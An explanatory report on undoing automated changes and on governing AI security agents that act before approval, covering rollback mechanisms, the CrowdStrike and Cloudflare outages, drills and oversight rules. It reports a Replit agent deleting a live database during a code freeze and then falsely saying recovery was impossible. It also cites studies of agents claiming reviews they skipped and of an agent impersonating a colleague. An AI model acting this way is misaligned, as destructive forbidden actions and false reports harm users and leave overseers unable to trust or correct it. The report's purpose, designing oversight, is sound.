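With Known Issue Rollback, Microsoft withdraws a bad change without being asked. It ships the old code alongside the new, so changing a setting restores the old code at the computer's next restart. On computers that a company manages itself, an administrator may have to distribute the setting. Microsoft uses the rollback only for changes that don't concern security, because withdrawing a security fix could expose the computer. This limit avoids that risk, but it means the rollback can't help with faulty security patches, where the choice between keeping and withdrawing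 a patch is hardest.

Apple lets users remove some security fixes. In July 2023, it used an earlier version of this mechanism, called Rapid Security Response, to fix a flaw that attackers were reportedly already using. The fix changed how Safari identified itself to websites, and some sites stopped displaying properly. Apple withdrew the fix, told affected users how to remove it and released a corrected one a few days later. Users who removed the first fix could view those sites properly again, but were open to the attack until the corrected fix arrived.

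WordPress, the software behind many websites, has reversed failed automatic plugin updates since version 6.6 in 2024. It keeps a copy of the old plugin, installs the new one and loads the site to check for a fatal error, which stops the page from working. If it finds one, it restores the old copy and emails the administrator. A plugin that loads properly but charges customers the wrong price would pass this check. The temporary copy isn't meant as a long-term backup, so an administrator who notices the wrong price the next day will need another way to restore the old version.

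### Why an old version may no longer work

Some devices won't install older software. An attacker who could reinstall an older version could also bring back its security holes, so the maker adds downgrade protection. The device stores a number that can only increase, and it won't start software with a lower one. Google did this on its Pixel 6 phones with Android 13 in 2022, and owners could no longer return to Android 12 after updating.

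The same protection blocks a legitimate rollback, since the device can't distinguish an engineer from an attacker by the version number alone. If such an update turns out to be faulty, the maker has to release a corrected version with an equal or higher number. The agent should check whether an update raises the number before treating it as reversible. It could also install the new software first and raise the number only after the waiting time has passed, if the device allows these steps to be separated.

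Database changes cause a different problem, because the old program may not work with the changed database. Suppose a shop's patch replaces the single column for a customer's address with separate columns for street, town and postcode. If an agent puts back the old program without changing the database, the program will stop when it can't find the single column, and the faulty checkout will no longer work at all.

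Restoring a copy of the database made before the patch would solve that, but the shop would lose every order placed since.

Programmers can avoid this by making the change in stages. They add the new columns but keep the old one, and for a while the program writes each address to both, so the old version of the program still works. They delete the old column in a later release, when nobody expects to go back. That deletion closes the reversal window, so an agent should ask before making it.

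### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company sent Windows computers a new configuration file, Channel File 291, to help Falcon recognise attacks that misuse a Windows feature for passing messages between programs. The file was installed automatically, which carries the same risk as automatic patching, although it didn't fix a security hole. It made Windows crash, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes after sending it. By then it had affected about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate.

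The company's root cause analysis traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, while the Falcon code that fed it supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch for months because earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. One of the rules sent on 19 July did require Falcon to check that field. Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there, and because it runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

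A checking program should have caught the mismatch, but it was built on the false assumption that Falcon would supply all 21 values. Earlier files of the same type had worked in production, which gave CrowdStrike confidence in this one. The company released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection applied to configuration files, so even customers who stayed behind received the faulty one straight away.

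Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could fetch the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts, but for many, somebody had to start the computer in a repair mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, this could also require a recovery key. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

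CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to undo the effects. A staged rollout would have helped much more than a faster withdrawal. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a few thousand computers first and treated a lack of response as failure, it could have stopped the release before the file reached millions. It has since added staged release for these files, given customers more control over when they receive them, and made Falcon check the number of inputs.

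### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's outage began while its engineers were protecting customers from a security flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall inspects the contents of requests for signs of an attack, but it held only the first 128 kilobytes in memory. The engineers began raising that limit to one megabyte so that the firewall could examine larger requests (Cloudflare, 2025).

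They released the larger limit gradually, and during the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. The tool didn't affect customers' traffic, so they switched it off through a separate configuration system, which sends a change to every server within seconds.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:47 | Engineers switch off the testing tool; errors begin |
| 08:48 | The change has reached the whole network |
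| 08:50 | Automatic alerts lead Cloudflare to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Engineers reverse the change |
| 09:12 | The reversal has reached the whole network; traffic recovers |

The engineers had switched off the tool with a killswitch, which quickly disables a firewall rule that causes problems. They had used the killswitch before and followed the standard procedure, but they had never used it on a rule that runs another set of rules, as the testing tool's rule did. Cloudflare's older traffic-handling program correctly skipped that rule, then looked for its results, found none and returned an error page instead of the website. The bug had been there for years. The company's newer program, written in a programming language that prevents this type of mistake, was unaffected.

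The killswitch, a feature for reversing mistakes, had thus caused a failure itself. An operator should test a killswitch on every type of rule it may have to disable, to avoid discovering an untested combination during an emergency. The incident with the testing tool also shows that switching something off is a change like any other and should be rolled out in stages, even when it seems harmless.

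According to Cloudflare, the outage affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves. The company also writes in the same report that this outage and a longer one on 18 November led to errors for "nearly all of our customer base". The 28% figure fits the cause better, since only customers who used both the older program and a particular set of firewall rules got the error. However, that figure measures traffic, and the share of customers affected could be different.

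Of the outage's 25 minutes, 21 passed between the declaration of an incident and the engineers' reversal of the change, which then took a minute to reach the network. If the same alerts had triggered an automatic reversal at 08:50, the outage might have lasted about four minutes. Even if the alerts had come from an unrelated fault, an automatic reversal would have done little harm, because it would only have turned an internal tool back on.

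Cloudflare recovered far faster than CrowdStrike's customers because its servers kept running and could still receive the correction. Both companies staged their software releases but sent configuration changes to every machine at once. Cloudflare had begun to fix this after the November outage but hadn't finished. It now plans to give configuration changes the same health checks and quick rollback as software. It stopped all changes to its network while it worked on this effort, which it later named "Code Orange: Fail Small".

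Cloudflare also plans to have some systems respond to a corrupt configuration file by returning to a known good state or letting traffic through without scoring it for danger, instead of blocking it. This keeps websites available but could also let an attacker's request through. Cloudflare expects to let customers choose in some cases. A newspaper might prefer to stay online, while a bank might prefer to block everything until an engineer has looked at the problem.

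### Patches written by AI

AI systems are increasing the number of patches to install. In August 2026, two groups of researchers using AI models independently found the PHP flaws, in code that dates from 2012 or earlier. Lupa.cz, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, reports that three separate teams reached the same result within about five weeks. If several defenders can find an old flaw within weeks of each other, an attacker with similar tools may find it too.

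Some systems also write the fix, but these have generally been approval-first, meaning that a human reviews the fix before its release. When Google DeepMind announced CodeMender in October 2025, it reported that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. OpenAI's Aardvark, announced the same month, attached a proposed patch to each flaw for a human to review. Anthropic's Claude Code Security, from February 2026, suggests fixes that a developer has to approve.

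Systems have written patches without human help in competitions. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA held in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. However, a bad patch in a contest only loses points and does not drive away customers.

Passing tests is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined AI-written fixes on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They found that 7.8% of the fixes counted as correct failed the original developers' full set of tests, because the benchmark ran only some of them. Of the fixes that did pass, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' own. A reviewer would want to see each difference, though not all are errors, since programmers can reasonably solve a problem in different ways.

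Security patches can be harder. On SEC-bench, a 2025 test built from real security flaws, the best agent fixed 34%. Newer models are considerably stronger, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026. But a better model doesn't fix the weakness in the tests. A patch can pass by blocking the one attack in the test while a slightly different attack still works, or by disabling a feature that customers need.

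A staged rollout won't catch the first of these faults, because health checks show whether the patched machines still work, and a machine with a useless security patch does. The company would then wrongly mark the hole as closed. Before release, somebody has to try variations of the attack against the patched program, preferably with tests hidden from the model that wrote the patch.

An operator can still automate most of the work around that review. An agent could write the patch, run the tests and prepare the rollback while the reviewer is asleep. It could also add a temporary filter against the known attack immediately, because it can remove the filter if customers are blocked. Once the reviewer approves the patch, the agent could install it on the first 20 machines and then continue to the rest without asking again.

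## Testing the arrangement and widening or withdrawing authority

The company doesn't know whether its reversal window works until somebody has pressed "Reconnect" and seen the laptop come back online. Before the company lets the agent act first, staff should test reversing every action on the agent's permitted list, on a copy of the company's systems realistic enough to fail in the same ways.

### Drills before launch

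| Drill | How to run it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reversal | The agent isolates a test laptop and an analyst reconnects it | The laptop reaches everything it reached before |
| Later work | A colleague edits the firewall after the agent does | The colleague's edit survives, or the reversal stops and reports a conflict |
| Agent stopped | An engineer shuts the agent down just after it acts | The analyst finds the record and reverses the action without the agent |
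| Usual login unavailable | An engineer blocks the normal sign-in service | The emergency account works |
| Night | A page goes out at 03:00 to whoever is on duty | A confirmed reversal before the window closes |

Running the night drill at 15:00 with an analyst who is expecting it would test the button, but not whether the analyst can respond when woken without warning. Companies will be tempted to do this because the night drill disrupts somebody's sleep. Staff can know that drills happen without knowing the dates. The third and fourth drills are also worth combining, since an intruder who takes over the sign-in service may well stop the agent too.

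Staff should judge each drill by inspecting the laptop or firewall itself, because an agent could easily accept a false "reconnected" message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with faulty tools. Agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a believable but wrong value.

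Good performance on ordinary tasks is little evidence that an agent can recover from faults. Sah and colleagues ran each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with the service's reply lost. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs. When they completed a task normally, they also completed it with the reply lost only 47% of the time. These agents used small open-weight models, but commercial models showed a similar gap.

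The recovery methods performed about equally well when the fault struck before the service had changed anything, but simple retries, idempotency keys and a local journal all failed on the tasks tested when it struck partway through a multi-part change. A drill should therefore cut the connection before, during and after the action. For the laptop, "during" could mean after the agent has blocked the network but before it has signed the user out.

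### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his post quoted in the AI Incident Database. He found that the rollback worked.

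Press accounts differ on this point. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data "manually". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says he couldn't roll back the changes, but also reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said there were backups. Lemkin's own words, which LatestLY also reproduces, are the best evidence because he was trying to recover the data himself. However, even a successful rollback doesn't prove that every record was recovered.

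Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, it had not tested whether the database could be restored. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand while a usable copy existed. The opposite mistake would be worse for a reversal window, because an analyst who is wrongly told that an action is reversible may wait until it is too late to limit the damage.

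Agents also misreport their own checks. In 68% of runs in another study that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were told to review. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

According to what appears to be Replit's own description, quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers the user's edits, database changes and the AI's conversation history. Even a working rollback could therefore erase later work and part of the record of what went wrong, so a user should save both first.

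Masad announced better rollback, a planning-only mode and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. The separation probably matters most, because it keeps development mistakes from affecting customers' data. A trial deletion and restore on the first day would have shown Lemkin what rollback could do before he needed it.

### What to measure in use

Once the agent is live, the operator should track six things:

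| Measure | How to count it | What a bad result may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Mistakes found by reversals, complaints and random review | A poor detector or a change in normal activity |
| Time to acknowledge | From the action to the first human response, including the slowest cases | Too few staff or unreliable paging |
| Windows that closed unread | Actions that nobody opened in time | Absent reviewers |
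| Failed reversals | Attempts that didn't restore the agreed state | Missing copies, expired permissions or untested tools |
| Later work lost | Other people's changes that a reversal erased | A reversal that restores too much |
| Harm before reversal | Hours of lost work, failed sales or missed appointments | Slow review, or actions that are too large |

The number of reversals doesn't reliably measure the number of mistakes. Suppose two companies each isolate 1,000 laptops in a month and reverse five of the isolations, a reversal rate of 0.5%. At the first, analysts examine every case and the agent is usually right. At the second, hardly anybody checks, and the five reversals happen because employees complain loudly enough to get their laptops back.

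A random review can distinguish the two companies. Each company picks 100 of its 995 unreversed isolations at random and investigates them. If the first finds no mistakes and the second finds 12, the second has probably left about 120 employees wrongly cut off. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 60 to 200, but even 60 is 12 times the number of reversals.

A program should choose the sample of cases to review, because analysts might pick easy ones. The reviewer should not have handled the original alert, and should see the logs before seeing what the agent or the analyst concluded. If the logs aren't enough to judge a case, it counts as unresolved, because counting it as correct would reward the agent for keeping poor records.

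Reviewers make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could settle the question. For the laptop, that evidence would show which program read the passwords and who installed it. Adding a few cases with known mistakes to the review would show how many errors the reviewers catch.

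Random review can wait until morning, so it requires no night staff. But it comes too late to help the employee in the sampled case, and it can't replace the analyst who watches the reversal window.

### How much evidence is enough to widen authority

Suppose an independent reviewer checks 300 isolations and finds no errors. The agent's true error rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 correct actions in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. For *n* checks without an error, the upper bound comes from

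(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*. If the reviewer had checked only a random 120 of the 300 isolations, the bound would be about 2.5%. The other 180 add nothing to the evidence, even if nobody complained about them.

A single error among 300 checks raises the bound to about 1.6%. Getting back to 1% would take about 470 checks with no second error. All of these figures depend on assumptions that are easy to break:

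| Assumption | How it can fail | What 300 clean checks then show |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent | The isolations came from 30 incidents, each right or wrong as a whole | At most about 10% of incidents are wrong |
| Reviewers catch every mistake | They catch half | An error rate of up to about 2% |
| The agent stays the same | An update arrived after the first 200 | Up to about 3% for the new version |
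| Future cases resemble past ones | Every check involved an office laptop | Nothing about payment servers |
| The operator fixed the number of checks in advance | The count restarts after every mistake until 300 in a row are clean | Much less; an agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 63% chance of a clean run within 20 attempts |

The first assumption, that the checks are independent, is the most likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues recommend treating each task as a cluster when estimating uncertainty, because the steps within a task are correlated. A company that counts each isolated device as a check, instead of each incident, can collect 300 checks in an afternoon, but many of them may come from the same incident.

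The acceptable error rate depends on how much a mistake costs. With the invented figures from earlier, acting first on the payment server was worthwhile if the agent was right more than about 91% of the time. Thirty-two checks without an error would support that. But a company that loses $500,000 through one mistake may not want to rely on an average, and could sensibly ask for more checks. For the ordinary laptop, where even a 4% chance of an attack justified acting, the agent is usually accurate enough, and the operator should worry more about whether the reversal works.

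Reversals should be counted separately. Twenty successful drills with no failures are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence, and lowering that bound to 5% requires 59. Repeating the same easy case 59 times doesn't count as 59 separate tests.

The operator can collect evidence about the agent's judgment before letting it act. Under approval-first, staff can review each proposal. The agent can also run silently and record what it would have done, much as Microsoft tests new detectors. Neither method shows an action's effects, such as whether isolating a laptop breaks a shared printer, so the first live actions still need close attention. Widening one limit at a time, such as the group of laptops or the cap on open actions, helps staff trace a sudden rise in mistakes to the change that caused it.

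### When to take authority back

An agent should immediately go back to seeking approval before an action after events such as a failed reversal, a missing saved copy, an emergency login that doesn't work, or a reversal window that closed before anyone was available to read the notification. It should also seek approval first after getting a new model, tool or set of permissions, until staff have repeated the relevant drills. In all these cases, the evidence that justified acting first no longer describes the system in use.

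A single wrong action shouldn't automatically lead to withdrawal of the agent's authority. An agent that takes 300 actions a month with a 1% error rate will average three mistakes a month. If the mistakes are independent, eight or more would occur by chance in only about 1% of months, so eight in a month is a reasonable trigger for withdrawal. A mistake that causes unexpected harm, such as cutting off a hospital's admissions desk, deserves a review even if it is the only one that month.

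Withdrawing authority also carries a risk, because an intruder gains time whenever the agent has to ask for approval. The operator could let the agent keep blocking single addresses but require approval to block a whole laptop. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) includes narrowing an agent's permissions among six responses beyond allowing or denying a request.

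Anyone on duty should be able to withdraw the agent's authority, but restoring it should require a second person and fresh evidence. Withdrawal doesn't resolve actions that are still open, so someone has to review any laptops the agent had already isolated.

### Which controls reach which errors

Repeated mistakes call for a better control, often something other than a rollback button. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from multi-agent systems and judged which controls could have both detected the original error and reached the part of the system it affected. Several controls could apply to the same run.

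| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| A task contract that fixes the goal and limits at the start | 67% |
| Checking a belief against the real system before acting on it | 43% |
| A rule that stops an agent that is getting nowhere | 40% |
| A recorded source for each stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1% |

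Checkpoints score so low because they don't detect errors. Setting detection aside, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough to repair the error in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the error.

Errors usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. No response removed the error completely, and typically the agent changed its next step but kept the false belief behind it. This is another reason why a reversal should stop the agent from acting on the same evidence again.

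One case in the paper shows that an error can persist even after the agent's own state is restored. In a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", messaged somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have undone the name change. A rule against editing the staff directory would have prevented it, and a limit on repeated waiting would have ended the run much sooner.

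These percentages are estimates, because a language model, Claude, read and judged the runs, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often a judge would interrupt a successful run. In 92 of the runs, no action changed a shared or outside system, so the study also offers little evidence about reversing real-world effects.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recovery itself does harm. An agent carried out household tasks in a text simulation, sometimes with outdated information about its surroundings. The researchers split each run into two identical copies, one that continued unchanged and one in which the agent looked at its surroundings again.

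Across 106 tasks, looking again immediately after receiving outdated information turned 17 failures into successes and ten successes into failures. When the information was already correct, looking again turned two failures into successes and six successes into failures. The average effects could be due to chance, but the paired runs show that the same recovery step can help with one task and harm another, which a success rate alone would not show.

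Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to decide when a second look was worthwhile. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs, with 11 rescues and two harms. A simpler error detector that intervened about as often made six rescues and no harms, and the difference in success rates could be due to chance. The experiment used one fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, so the figures don't transfer to incident response. But operators can use the same paired method on a test copy of their system, running the same fault with and without an automatic repair. They can also include healthy services to see how often the repair breaks them.

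### What official texts ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, says the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, as appropriate and proportionate, and to stop the system safely. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed starting dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

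Many security agents probably fall outside the article. Annex III includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but recital 55 of the act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. An agent that repairs a water company's control system could fall within the article, and its operator would need legal advice.

Where Article 14 applies, a tested reversal window could help meet the requirement to reverse outputs if an informed person is on duty, but probably not if it closes while everybody is asleep. It's unclear whether "output" includes everything that follows from a decision, such as the time an employee loses while locked out.

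A reversal window also doesn't provide the stop function. If the agent is moving customers to another server, an immediate halt might strand them between servers, so the operator has to define and test a safe stopping point. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated output. Random review would give them evidence of it.

Article 14 generally rules out acting first on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

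*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current guidance of NIST, the US standards institute, and replaces a 2012 edition. The guidance is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which describes outcomes and lets organisations choose how to reach them. The framework's examples of containment include both automatic action by security software and actions that responders choose by hand, so it is compatible with agents that act first. It also calls for organisations to check backups before restoring from them and to learn from exercises. Reversal drills would help with both, but a notification and an undo button wouldn't be a complete incident-response plan.

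The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, treats reversibility as one factor in an agent's risk and recommends human approval at important points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Isolating an ordinary laptop before notifying anyone would fit that advice fairly well. Isolating a payment server that way is doubtful, because the action is reversible but the stakes are high.

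Industrial equipment needs more caution. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies abroad published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which calls for human oversight and fail-safe measures where AI works with physical machinery. If an agent disconnects the controller of a chemical pump, the pump has to stay safe until an engineer reconnects it, even if that takes less than a minute.
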